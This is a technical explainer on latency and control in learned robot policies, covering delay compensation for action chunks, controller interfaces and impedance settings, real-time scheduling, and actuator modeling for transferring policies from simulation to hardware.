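$$\hat{s}_{t+d} = s_t + \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} a_{t+k}$$

Suppose the gripper is ten centimeters from the shelf, and each of the six commands left before the switch moves it half a centimeter closer. VLASH gives the policy a distance of seven centimeters instead of ten. The camera image is still the old one, so the policy gets an up-to-date position for the arm but not for the cup.

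**Correcting each command.** A method called A2C2 adds a small network that runs before every command. The large policy still supplies the chunk, and the small network adjusts each command using the latest observation:

$$a^{\text{executed}} = a^{\text{planned}} + \Delta a$$

The small network also receives the planned command and that command's position in the chunk, which indicates how old the plan is. It takes about seven milliseconds to run on a consumer graphics card, so it fits within a 20-millisecond control period. A2C2 is the only one of these methods that can respond if the cup is nudged in the middle of a chunk. How well it responds depends on what the small network has learned, because the large policy receives no new observations until its next computation.

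### The comparison of May 2026

The original tests of these four methods used different tasks, mostly with delays of no more than four control periods. Agouzoul compared all four and naive switching on two sets of simulated tasks, with delays of up to 20 control periods.

The first set, Kinetix, consists of two-dimensional physics tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. With chunks of 16 commands and a delay of eight control periods, A2C2 succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, compared with fewer than 40% for naive switching. Training with simulated delay did better than the original RTC when the delay exceeded one control period. In a second round of tests with chunks of 30 commands, the original RTC barely improved on naive switching at the longest delays.

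The second set, LIBERO, has 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Here the policy was SmolVLA, a fairly small VLA with chunks of 50 commands. The approximate success rates were:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 control periods |
|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 61% | 10–12% |
| Original RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 8 | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained with delays of up to 16 | 57–61% | 56% |
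| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Each figure is based on 400 attempts, so differences of a few points, such as A2C2's two-point lead over VLASH at the longest delay, may be due to chance. At delays between four and 15, A2C2 led more clearly, by about ten points.

A delay of 20 commands can occur on real hardware. Agouzoul measured 405 milliseconds per chunk for SmolVLA on an RTX 3090, an older consumer graphics card. At 50 commands a second, that is a delay of 20 commands. RTC increased the time to 470 milliseconds and the delay to 23. The version trained with simulated delay took no longer than the unmodified policy.

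The ranking on LIBERO differed from the one on Kinetix mainly because training with simulated delay lost most of its advantage and VLASH moved close to the top at long delays.

On LIBERO, VLASH received information that a real robot would not have. The commands are speeds and the robot's state consists of positions, so the program could not calculate the future state by simply adding up the commands. Agouzoul followed the VLASH developers' code and gave the policy the robot's true future states from the recorded demonstrations. The paper therefore treats VLASH's LIBERO results as an upper limit. Giving VLASH similar information on Kinetix made little difference, which suggests that the information may not explain much of VLASH's performance on LIBERO, but the two sets of tasks are too different for this to be conclusive.

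Eight frozen commands make up half of a 16-command chunk but only 16% of a 50-command one, which counts against Agouzoul's suggestion that longer chunks put the methods that freeze commands at a disadvantage because more of each chunk is already fixed. How often the robot switched chunks may matter more. On Kinetix, it switched to a new chunk as often as the delay allowed, while the standard setting on LIBERO was to execute all 50 commands before switching. Executing all 50 leaves more time for errors to build up without new images, and A2C2 is the method best able to correct them.

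The test procedure may also explain why the original RTC did best with no delay, when it had nothing to compensate for. Its settings allowed a new computation after as few as ten commands, so it may have used new images more often.

RTC's collapse on LIBERO is hard to reconcile with the match test, where it coped with a delay of 16 and chunks of the same length. The models were different, and five of the six physical tasks let the robot retry until time ran out, which may have hidden some errors. Agouzoul did not test any method on a physical robot, and used the developers' settings without further tuning. Each simulated test had a fixed delay, whereas real delays vary with the network and the computer's workload.

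The evidence favors A2C2 for policies with long chunks. RTC is the easier choice if a developer cannot retrain the policy and expects only short delays. The two can also be combined, though Agouzoul did not explore this in depth.

### What faster hardware can fix

A faster chip shortens the model's computation but not the trip to the server and back. In Agouzoul's table, the B100 computes a chunk in 3.2 milliseconds, but the slow cloud connection brings the total to 273.4 milliseconds. Even an infinitely fast chip would leave 270 milliseconds and a delay of 13. That robot would do better with a slower onboard computer such as the Jetson Thor, which has an estimated delay of two.

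On-board computers have limited memory and power, so developers often have to shrink the model. In December 2026, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released Ash, a version of π0.5 with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 3.6 billion. According to menow.fr's *Ash fait tourner une IA de robot sans cloud*, the model runs on an Nvidia board with eight gigabytes of memory and takes about 230 milliseconds per chunk. At 50 commands a second, that is a delay of 11 commands. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, a chunk took 7.1 seconds.

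In Multiverse's own tests, the smaller model was no less capable than the original. Ash succeeded in 41.8% of attempts on a benchmark of 120 tasks, compared with 30.6% for the original π0.5. However, Multiverse had also retrained Ash, so these results don't isolate the effect of shrinking the model, and the tests were run in simulation rather than on a physical robot.

Hardware will improve, but the models may grow just as quickly. Physical Intelligence expects the best VLAs to get larger as robot datasets grow, and does not want on-board computers to limit their size. Faster hardware also cannot fix a weak policy. Even with no delay, SmolVLA failed about four in ten LIBERO attempts under naive switching.

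### General-purpose models that take seconds

General-purpose models have far longer delays than VLAs. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports on a simulated test by Nvidia in which GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per computation when it controlled the robot directly. The cup on the belt would travel more than nine meters in that time. π0.5 took only milliseconds but succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, compared with Astra's 66.3%. A slow model can evidently be better for tasks in which nothing moves until the robot touches it.

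RTC cannot bridge an 18-second gap with one-second chunks, so a robot directly controlled by such a model has to wait. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes the model's pauses of several seconds between movements as far too slow for most robot tasks. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had to adjust for Astra's latency when testing it on a physical two-armed robot. Astra still achieved 90% success at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

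Developers can reduce the waiting without a faster model by having the robot do more after each reply. Robocurve did this in the three-bottle experiment with new control tools, which it developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Laurente-Ticong explains that the tools let Astra send several commands without waiting for another reply between them. With the tools, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and the median time fell by about three-quarters.

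Both versions were allowed the same number of model calls, so some of the original failures may have happened because Astra used up its calls on small movements. The published figures do not break down the failures by cause. If the two versions were equally good, a difference of five successes would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

Sending several commands at once makes the robot move for longer without new images from the model. That is reasonable for bottles on a table, which do not move by themselves, but it would be a poor choice for the belt. Astra's gains from shorter motions in the *JustRUA* tests suggest that it may not suit delicate work either.

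### Two-speed designs

A two-speed design uses a slow, capable model as the planner and a fast, more limited model as the policy. The robot doesn't have to stop and wait for the planner as long as the planner's last instruction is still valid.

Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system of this kind for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has since been hidden. GPT-6 Astra chooses a subgoal and π0.5 carries it out. After each segment of the motion, a third, smaller model checks whether the subgoal is complete. The system calls Astra again only when the subgoal is complete or a particular event occurs. It succeeded in 79.1% of episodes, about 35 percentage points above the best earlier result without privileged information, and called Astra fewer than four times per episode.

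Dividing the work this way has limits. Black and colleagues point out that the fast part must stay small and that the whole design needs its own training method. The fast part also has to detect when an instruction no longer makes sense. If a child puts a hand on the shelf while the robot is carrying the cup there, π0.5 has to react on its own, or the checking model has to detect the problem. Astra may assess the danger better than either of them, but it does not receive the new image until the next call. The robot's safe stopping distance therefore has to allow for the delay of the slowest part of the system, or a separate safety system has to stop the robot.

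A two-speed robot whose fast part runs on board can also keep working for a while if it loses its connection to the large model. A robot whose only policy runs on a remote server can at most finish its current chunk, which for π0.5 is less than a second of motion. In interviews about Astra, Zeyu Shen of Princeton and Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon both expected robots to keep needing a small model of their own. The joint controller has to be on the robot in any case, because it sends 1,000 commands a second. That leaves one millisecond for each, and even a good wireless link can't guarantee a delay that short.

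## How controllers execute the model's commands

The numbers that a policy outputs are often neither angles nor torques. In many systems they lie between −1 and 1, one for each joint, and conventional software turns them into motion. Sangwan and Zhang (2026), in *Same Label, Different Interface*, set out the steps for a simulated Franka arm whose policy makes 15 decisions a second:

1. The software clips each number to the range from −1 to 1, so a stray 3 becomes 1.
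2. A filter blends the number with earlier ones to smooth the command.
3. A scale converts the result into a change of angle in radians. One radian is about 57 degrees.
4. The software adds this change to the joint's present angle to get a target, and keeps the target fixed until the next decision.
5. A feedback controller compares the joint with the target and computes a torque, eight times per decision.
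6. A limiter cuts any torque above the joint's maximum.

The filter gives each new number a weight of 0.2 and the previous filtered value a weight of 0.8. If the policy's output jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, the filtered value is 0.1 at the first decision, 0.18 at the second and about 0.45 at the tenth, which comes 0.6 seconds after the first. The filter makes the arm's motion smoother but slows its response, adding to the delay from the model's computing time.

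### The position control law

The feedback controller in step five usually follows a simple rule:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*}-q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here τ is the torque, *q\** the target angle, *q* the measured angle and *q̇* the joint's speed. *K*p is the stiffness, which acts like a spring drawing the joint towards the target, pulling harder the further the joint is from it. *K*d is the damping, which resists motion. A stiff joint follows its target closely but pushes hard against anything in the way. With too little damping, the joint overshoots and swings back and forth, and with too much it moves sluggishly. Real controllers usually add a torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

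Sangwan and Zhang use a stiffness of 80 newton-meters per radian. Suppose a joint is at rest and the filtered output has settled at 0.5. The torque then depends on the scale:

| | Small scale | Large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.0348 radians | 2.897 radians |
| Requested change (0.5 × scale) | 0.0174 radians, or 1 degree | 1.449 radians, or 83 degrees |
| Torque (80 × change) | 1.4 newton-meters | 116 newton-meters |
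| Torque after the limit of 87 | 1.4 newton-meters | 87 newton-meters |

The policy's output is 0.5 in both columns, and an engineer could correctly call both systems "joint-position control". The large scale also leaves the policy with very little fine control. In a wrist joint limited to 12 newton-meters, every output above about 0.05 initially produces maximum torque.

### How the interface affects learning

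Sangwan and Zhang tested how much these details matter when a policy learns by trial and error. In simulation, they trained policies for three assembly tasks: putting a peg in a hole, meshing a gear and threading a nut. They compared five interfaces, three that set positions and two that set speeds, and trained ten policies from scratch for each combination of task and interface. All 150 policies had the same learning program and training budget. The researchers then tested each policy in 128 simulated scenes. With the position interfaces, the number of policies out of ten that succeeded in at least half the scenes was:

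| Position interface | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale, with filter | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Large scale, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small scale, no filter | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The large scale was deliberately extreme, at 67 to 105 times the small one, depending on the joint and task. Smaller errors in the scale may do little harm, since all six policies trained on the peg task with half or twice the small scale still passed. Every policy learned with its own interface from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone changes the scale after training.

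The velocity interfaces set a target speed instead of a target angle. With the same small scale, an output of 0.5 initially produced about 10.4 newton-meters in the larger joints, compared with 1.4 under position control. When the researchers rescaled the speeds so that equal outputs gave equal initial torques, the number of successful policies rose from six to nine on the gear task and from zero to four on the nut task, but did not change on the peg task.

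Even with equal initial torques, velocity control's median success rate was 100 percentage points below position control's on the peg task and about 31 points below it on the gear task. On the nut task, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The two controllers still behave differently because a position controller's pull weakens as the joint approaches its target, while a velocity controller responds only to speed. Retuning the learning program for each interface might narrow the gaps. The results come from one simulated arm, so they are stronger evidence that controller details can determine an experiment's outcome than that position control is generally better.

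### What a target is measured from

A policy can give a target as an absolute angle ("40 degrees") or as a change from a starting point. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in more than 13,000 attempts on physical robots, using over 500 policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. Policies worked better when they gave targets as changes. When the more powerful of two kinds of policy controlled joint angles, it scored an average of 88.0 out of 100 with changes and 79.6 with absolute angles. These averages include some simulated tasks, and the scores on physical robots give partial credit.

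The error in an action chunk also depends on the angle from which each command is measured. If each command is a change from the previous one, errors add up, so 30 commands that are each 0.1 degrees too large leave the joint 3 degrees off. If each command is a change from the joint's angle at the start of the chunk, the last command is off by only its own 0.1 degrees. In tests on a physical arm, measuring from the start of the chunk improved scores by more than 10% on average.

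Feng and colleagues also compared joint angles with hand positions. Joint angles generally did better when a policy had plenty of training on one robot, while hand positions did better when a policy had to work across different robots, since "five centimeters to the left" means the same for any arm. Hand positions require an extra calculation to convert each one into joint angles, and this can become unreliable in some poses.

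### Stiffness and damping for learned policies

Engineers traditionally give controllers low stiffness for tasks with a lot of contact and high stiffness for precise ones. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) argues that this reasoning fails when a learned policy sets the controller's targets, because the policy can react to a push by moving the target. In one demonstration, a policy with a soft controller resisted pushes about five times as firmly as a policy whose controller was 32 times stiffer. The researchers therefore asked which controller settings make a policy easier to train and to transfer to a real robot.

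For imitation, they needed demonstrations that differed only in the controller settings. People move differently with a soft arm than with a stiff one, so separate recordings would not have been comparable. The researchers instead recorded the torques once, in simulation, and solved the control law for the targets that would have produced the same torques at each setting:

$$q^{*} = q + \frac{\tau + K_d\,\dot q}{K_p}$$

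The motion stayed almost the same, but the numbers the policy had to learn changed. Low stiffness with high damping gave the best results on all six tasks. With settings in that range, policies stacked blocks successfully in 85.1% of attempts, compared with 39.0% at other settings. Success rates were 62.4% and 40.9% for hanging up a mug, and 12.7% and 6.9% for unloading a dish rack.

These policies succeeded more often even though they predicted the demonstrated commands less accurately. A soft controller turns a wrong target into a smaller force, and damping absorbs the disturbance. For a single joint with random errors of variance σ² in its targets, Bronars and colleagues derive:

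$$\text{variance of the position error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{K_p}{2K_d}$$

The factor is 10 with a stiffness of 80 and damping of 4, and 1.25 with a stiffness of 20 and damping of 8. The formula assumes that each error is independent of the last. Lower stiffness and higher damping do not reduce a persistent error, such as a wrong estimate of the cup's position, because even a soft spring eventually pulls the joint to the wrong place.

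Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, worked across the whole range of settings on all seven tasks tested. Each setting required retuning other parts of the training, but no range of settings was consistently easier.

In tests by Bronars and colleagues, policies transferred worst from simulation to hardware when the controller combined high stiffness with high damping. They tested 49 combinations of stiffness and damping. For each one, they adjusted the simulator to match a real Franka arm, trained policies to reach a given position, and ran the policies 30 times on the real arm. When the target was a set of joint angles, the mean squared difference between simulated and real motion was 0.043 with high stiffness and high damping, compared with 0.010 at other settings. When the target was a hand position, the differences were 0.198 and 0.123.

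The main failure was rapid shaking, which occurred only when a policy was reacting to the arm's measurements, not when the arm followed smooth commands. The researchers suspect a feedback effect in which the policy responds to a small difference from the simulation, the stiff controller follows forcefully, and the arm moves further from anything the policy encountered in training. Ordinary tests of the arm would not have revealed this, since the simulator matched the real arm best at these settings. Reducing the command rate from 100 a second to 10 cut the share of runs with shaking from 21.8% to 5.0%, although a policy that slow also reacts later to a nudged cup.

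Low stiffness with high damping is therefore a good default for policies that learn by imitation, as most VLAs do. The detailed evidence comes from simulation, but this setting also had the highest success rate of the four tested on the real arm, where each policy learned from 100 demonstrations recorded at its own setting. Current practice seems to be the opposite. Bronars and colleagues found that the arms in several large public collections of robot recordings followed their commands so closely that the controllers were probably stiff. Ease of use doesn't obviously explain this practice, because 12 people who operated an arm in 1,297 trials did about as well with the soft, heavily damped settings.

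There are limits in both directions. Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, derive a minimum stiffness and a maximum damping:

$$K_p \ge \frac{\tau_{\max}}{\alpha}, \qquad K_d < \frac{2I}{h}$$

In the formula for stiffness, τmax is the largest torque the task needs and α is how far the policy can shift the target from the joint's intended angle. A joint that must supply 20 newton-meters with a shift of at most 0.5 radians needs a stiffness of at least 40 newton-meters per radian. In the formula for damping, *I* is the inertia of whatever the joint is moving and *h* is the time between controller updates. If damping exceeds the formula's limit, each correction reverses the joint's motion and makes it faster, until the torque flips between its positive and negative maximum.

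A leg that pushes against the ground needs high stiffness, while a leg that swings freely has little inertia and tolerates less damping, so any fixed pair of stiffness and damping values is a compromise. Jammot and Özdil let the policy adjust both values during movement, which reproduced motions and contact forces more accurately, but only in simulation.

### A deadline every millisecond

Timing matters because if a controller misses every other update, *h* doubles and the maximum safe damping halves. Engineers call a deadline "hard" if a late result counts as a failure, even when the result is correct.

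An outside computer controlling the Franka arm must meet a hard deadline 1,000 times a second. According to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*, the round trip over the network, the computation on the outside computer and the robot's own processing must together fit into each millisecond. If they take longer, the robot discards the command.

The arm keeps moving when a single command is lost. If the computer was sending positions, the robot continues the motion at constant acceleration for the missing step. If it was sending torques, the robot repeats the last one. Repeating a torque is riskier because the torque no longer changes with the joint's position, so nothing pulls the joint back towards its target. The robot stops after 20 lost commands in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds. In that time, a robot hand moving at the arm's maximum speed of 3 meters a second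 travels 6 centimeters.

Meeting the deadline requires care with details that hardly matter in ordinary programs. Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* guide allows 500 microseconds between reading the arm's state and sending the next command. It warns programmers not to print text, pause or request new memory inside the loop, and advises them to connect the computer directly to the robot and turn off the processor's power saving. In the guide's example of a network test, the round trip takes 0.24 milliseconds on average and 0.50 at worst, which is half the cycle.

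### Limits the arm enforces itself

A robot may be unable to carry out a command that arrives on time. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* distinguishes between recommended and necessary conditions for a motion. The robot slightly adjusts a motion to meet the recommended conditions, but immediately aborts one that breaks a necessary condition. It also does not start moving if the first target is too far from the arm's actual position.

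The larger joints of the current model, the Franka Research 3, may move at up to 2.62 radians a second and accelerate at up to 10 radians per second squared. The one-degree change from the earlier example would break both limits if a program sent it as a single position command, because moving 0.0174 radians in one millisecond requires a speed of 17.4 radians a second. If the policy issues 50 commands a second and the program divides the change evenly over the 20 milliseconds between them, the speed drops to 0.87 radians a second, which is within the limit. But reaching that speed from rest within one cycle would take 87 times the permitted acceleration. Within the acceleration limit, a one-degree move that starts and ends at rest takes at least 83 milliseconds.

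Software between the policy and the arm therefore has to smooth the motion or send torques instead. Bronars and colleagues sent torques. Their policy chose targets 50 times a second, and a controller on the outside computer applied the control law 1,000 times a second. The arm limits how fast torque can change to 1,000 newton-meters a second, or one newton-meter per control cycle. A torque of 1.4 newton-meters can build up in two cycles, but one of 87 newton-meters would take 87 cycles.

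The speed limit also falls as a joint nears the end of its range, so that the joint can stop in time. About 0.1 radians from the end, the first joint may approach at no more than 0.44 radians a second, a sixth of its usual maximum.

These checks catch some of a policy's mistakes. For example, if a poorly handled switch between chunks causes a sudden jump in the commands, the checks can trigger an abort instead of a violent motion. But they apply only to the arm's movement. A command can satisfy every limit and still knock over the cup or hit someone's hand, so protecting people requires separate, certified safety functions.

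### Why ordinary operating systems are not enough

An ordinary operating system shares the processor among many programs to get as much total work done as possible. A real-time operating system instead limits how long an urgent program can wait. Engineers call this wait "latency" and call its variation from cycle to cycle "jitter". A constant delay is easier to handle than a varying one because the controller's designer can allow for it.

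Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*, measured the difference on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. They ran a controller for a simulated drone 250 times a second, which allows four milliseconds per cycle, while other programs kept the computer busy. They compared standard Linux with PREEMPT_RT, a version in which urgent tasks can interrupt most of the operating system's own work. The longest waits in 10,000 cycles per test were:

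| How the controller was scheduled | Standard Linux | PREEMPT_RT |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary program | 9.4 ms | 9.0 ms |
| With real-time priority | 1.8 ms | 0.2 ms |

A real-time kernel helped little unless the controller also had real-time priority. With both, the longest wait was about 6% of the drone's cycle. On standard Linux without priority, the controller could miss two whole cycles, during which the motors would keep following old commands. In the test with a 9.4-millisecond wait, the median wait was only 0.1 milliseconds, so average figures would not have shown the problem.

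The remaining 0.2 milliseconds probably comes from processor cores competing for shared memory, which no change to the scheduling can prevent. A wait that short matters little to the drone but would take up more than a fifth of the Franka arm's one-millisecond cycle. Simple dedicated control chips reduce the wait to 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds but are too weak to run a vision model. The measurements exclude delays from real sensors and motors, so a complete drone would have longer delays.

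### Delay and jitter in ROS 2

Many robots run ROS 2, a free software framework that connects programs for cameras, planning and control. The programs exchange messages, and each message or timer triggers a short function called a callback. Developers designed ROS 2 partly for time-critical work, but *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways it can delay or skip a control step.

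Most of these problems come from the executor, the part of ROS 2 that determines which callback runs next. The default version lists the callbacks that are ready, runs each to completion, and only then checks for new ones. It also lists each callback only once, even if it was triggered several times. Suppose a control step is due every 10 milliseconds and an image-processing callback on the same executor takes 35. Three control steps come due while that callback runs, but the executor runs only one of them, and late. The arm gets no new command for most of that time, even though the processor is working normally.

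Giving the control timer its own thread can help, though this isn't always feasible in a complex system. A multithreaded executor can introduce a different fault, in which some callbacks wait indefinitely because higher-priority ones keep running first. The executor's scheduling rules have also changed between releases, so updating ROS 2 can alter a robot's timing even if the robot's own code stays the same.

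Messages between programs add further delay. In one set of measurements that Casini and colleagues cite, ROS 2 took up to 50% longer to deliver small messages than the underlying communication software took by itself. In another, delays grew steadily on standard Linux under heavy load but stayed within bounds on PREEMPT_RT. One research group reduced jitter to almost zero by holding each result until a fixed time, which made the delay slightly longer but predictable.

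ROS 2 also has no built-in way to share a graphics processor, which is a problem for robots that run large neural networks. A policy and an object detector may compete for the same chip, so the policy's computing time can vary from one chunk to the next. Researchers have built schedulers to manage this sharing, one of which cut the total delay of critical tasks by up to 91%. But many such improvements exist only as separate research code, and Casini and colleagues consider adding them to the main version of ROS 2 the most important task. Until then, it is safer to use ROS 2 for cameras, planning and the policy, and to run the joint controller, which updates 1,000 times a second, as a separate real-time program.

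## Motors, wear and the gap between simulation and hardware

A joint can move wrongly even when its controller computes the right torque on time, because motors and gears don't deliver exactly the torque commanded. Simulators often leave out this error, which accounts for a large part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and in reality.

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, give an equation for one physical joint. In simplified form, it is:

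$$J\,\ddot q = \tau - d\,\dot q - \tau_f - \tau_{\text{load}}$$

Here *J* is the joint's inertia, *q̇* and *q̈* are its speed and acceleration, τ is the motor's torque, *d* is the damping, τf is the friction and τload is the torque from outside forces, such as the weight of a cup. Friction is the hardest term to model. A joint at rest does not move until the torque exceeds its static friction, which is usually higher than the friction when the joint is moving.

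The equation also leaves out several effects. Gears have play, so a motor that reverses direction turns slightly before the teeth touch again and the joint follows. Shafts and links flex under load, and the electronics respond with a delay. Wear gradually changes most of these quantities, so a model that fits a new robot becomes less accurate as the robot ages.

### Why fast motors are weak

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current through the windings, and current is what produces torque. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, express the limit as:

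$$(R\,i + N\omega\psi)^2 + (N\omega L\,i)^2 \le V_{\max}^2$$

In this formula, *i* is the current, ω the motor's speed, *R* the resistance of the windings, *L* their inductance, *N* the number of magnetic pole pairs and ψ the strength of the magnets. *V*max depends on the battery. Simpler models omit the second bracket, so they overestimate the torque available at high speed.

A drop in battery voltage matters most near a motor's top speed. At 80% of its top speed without a load, the motor generates a voltage that cancels 80% of the supply voltage, leaving 20% to drive current. If the battery voltage drops by 10%, only about half of that 20% remains, so the available torque falls by about half. Heat also reduces the available torque because hot copper has a higher resistance.

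### From a joint error to a missed cup

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.7 meters from its shoulder joint, and the controller has the stiffness of 80 newton-meters per radian used earlier. Near the target, the controller's pull falls below the static friction and the joint stops short. With 2 newton-meters of friction, it stops 2/80 = 0.025 radians from the target, which puts the hand 1.75 centimeters away from the cup. With invented but plausible values, other imperfections have these effects:

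| Imperfection | Error at the joint | Error at the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Static friction of 2 newton-meters | 0.025 radians | 17.5 mm |
| Delay of 20 milliseconds while turning at 1 radian a second | 0.020 radians | 14 mm |
| Flex under 20 newton-meters, with a gear stiffness of 5,000 newton-meters per radian | 0.004 radians | 2.8 mm |
| Play of 0.2 degrees in the gears | 0.0035 radians | 2.4 mm |

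Lowering the controller's stiffness to 20 would raise the friction error to 7 centimeters. Soft controllers make imitation easier, but the policy must then detect such an error and move the target further to correct it.

Yamamori and colleagues had a seven-jointed robot arm trace a figure eight. With the motors' factory controller, the real hand was on average 3.7 centimeters from its simulated position.

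### Measuring the machine

The most direct remedy is to measure the physical robot and use the results in the simulator. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies this to a robot hand with 16 motors. The researchers mounted one motor on a test bench with a pendulum, recorded its motion and fitted a model of the motor and its friction. They then played the same movements on the real hand and in simulation, and shifted the recordings in time until they matched, which gave the delays of the joint sensors, the commands and the camera. The simulation then followed the real hand closely, although all 16 simulated motors used values measured on a single physical one.

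*Booster Lab* (2026) reports torque limits for the Booster T1 humanoid based on measured torque-speed curves. The knee limit, for example, is 60 newton-meters at speeds up to 12.57 radians a second. The simulator also includes the inertia of the spinning rotor, which gears multiply by the square of their ratio. The 99:1 gears in Yamamori and colleagues' arm make a rotor's effective inertia at the joint 9,801 times larger.

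Measuring these values often requires a test stand and a torque sensor, though *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes how to infer them from recorded motion alone. But *TAM* (2026) points out that several combinations of values can explain the same recording. For example, a joint may accelerate slowly because its link is heavy or because its friction is high. A simulator that uses the wrong combination may reproduce the recorded motion but predict other motions incorrectly.

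Tao and colleagues obtained the best 2026 result for speed. They put their voltage limit into the simulator and trained a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot to sprint. It reached 12.4 meters a second in simulation and 11.65 outdoors, which is 6% slower, and ran 100 meters in 11.67 seconds. Two earlier robots in their comparison were 32% and 39% slower outdoors than in simulation. A third, whose developers had also modeled the motors' operating limits, was 9% slower. These robots differ in many other ways, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that modeling motor limits narrows the gap.

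Simulated tests isolate the effect of the motor model better. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy without speed-dependent torque limits, its top speed in a second, more realistic simulator was 11.0 meters a second instead of 12.4, because it had learned to rely on torque that the motors could not produce. A policy trained with the simpler formula, which omits the second bracket, reached 11.7 meters a second.

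### Randomizing the simulator

Since no measurement is perfect, developers also vary the simulated robot during training, a technique called domain randomization. At the start of each attempt, the program picks new random values for friction, mass, stiffness and other properties. A policy that succeeds across the whole range of values should also succeed on the physical robot, if the robot's true values lie within that range.

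For a walking humanoid, Yamamori and colleagues varied ground friction from 0.3 to 1.6, joint stiffness from 80 to 500 and the torso's center of mass by up to 5 centimeters. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) applies the technique to a robot hand's motors, varying their torque, speed and friction to account for manufacturing differences and temperature changes.

Policies trained on wide ranges tend to move cautiously, because a policy that must work for both a strong and a weak motor can't make full use of the strong one.

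Few studies measure how much randomization contributes by itself. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) did so in simulation for one kind of variation, weakened joints. Training with randomly weakened joints raised the average score of a four-legged robot on flat ground from 12.4 to 18.2. A policy without information about which joint is weak has to compromise, and when the policy also received a running estimate of each joint's strength, the score rose to 36.1. Randomization alone did not help an arm stack cubes. The success rate was 12.2% without randomization, 11.1% with it, and 27.4% when the policy had the estimates.

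### Learning a model of the actuator

Some actuators are too complicated to describe with a few measured values. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a small neural network instead of equations to model the actuators of ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a spring in each of its 12 actuators.

The researchers moved the robot's feet up and down at various speeds for less than four minutes while pushing it by hand. Sensors recorded each joint's position error, speed and torque 400 times a second, giving more than a million samples. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from the joint's current state and its states 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. Its average error was 0.74 newton-meters, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed an ideal actuator.

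They then trained walking policies in a simulator that used this network for every joint. On the physical robot, one policy reached 1.5 meters a second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2. The robot could not take a single step without falling when it used policies trained with the ideal model or with a conventional model that the team had tuned for more than a week.

The policies kept working for over three months as parts wore and the team made hardware changes, including a spring three times stiffer than the original. The actuator network may not be the only reason, because the team also trained the policies on 30 versions of the robot with different masses. The method needs torque measurements, which many commercial robots do not provide.

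### Learning a correction from real runs

A later method, ASAP, learns from the robot's whole motion and doesn't need torque sensors. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used it to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid athletic movements in four steps:

1. Train a policy in an ordinary simulator.
2. Run it on the physical robot and record the commands and the resulting motion.
3. Replay the commands in the simulator, and train a second network to adjust them until the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
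4. Keep that network in the simulator, train the policy further there, and then return the policy to the robot without the network.

If *f* is the simulator, *s* the robot's state, *a* the policy's command and Δ the learned adjustment, the corrected simulator is:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

If the simulated legs are too strong, the simulated robot can make a jump that the real one can't. The adjustment weakens the simulated legs until that jump fails in simulation too, and the policy has to learn a movement that works with weaker legs.

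On the physical robot, the average position error fell 18% for a kick, from 61.2 to 50.2 millimeters, and 30% for a movement that was not in the recordings, from 159 to 112 millimeters.

While the team was collecting the recordings, the movements overheated the motors and two G1 robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed over 400 recordings, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100.

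### Making the motor match the simulator

Yamamori and colleagues made the physical motors behave like the simulated ones instead of adjusting the simulator. Their program runs on each motor's driver 500 times a second. It computes how the ideal joint would respond to the policy's command, supplies the torque that should produce this response, and corrects any remaining difference. It also compares the commanded torque with the measured motion to estimate disturbances such as friction, and adds torque to cancel them.

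In the figure-eight test, the new method cut the average error at the hand from 3.7 centimeters to 1.3 millimeters, a 96.5% reduction. It is the most accurate of these 2026 results for an arm, but much of the gain came from replacing a poor factory controller. A simple, hand-tuned controller is a more reasonable baseline. It reduced the error to 4.7 millimeters, and the new method's error was 72% lower than that. Each figure is based on five runs.

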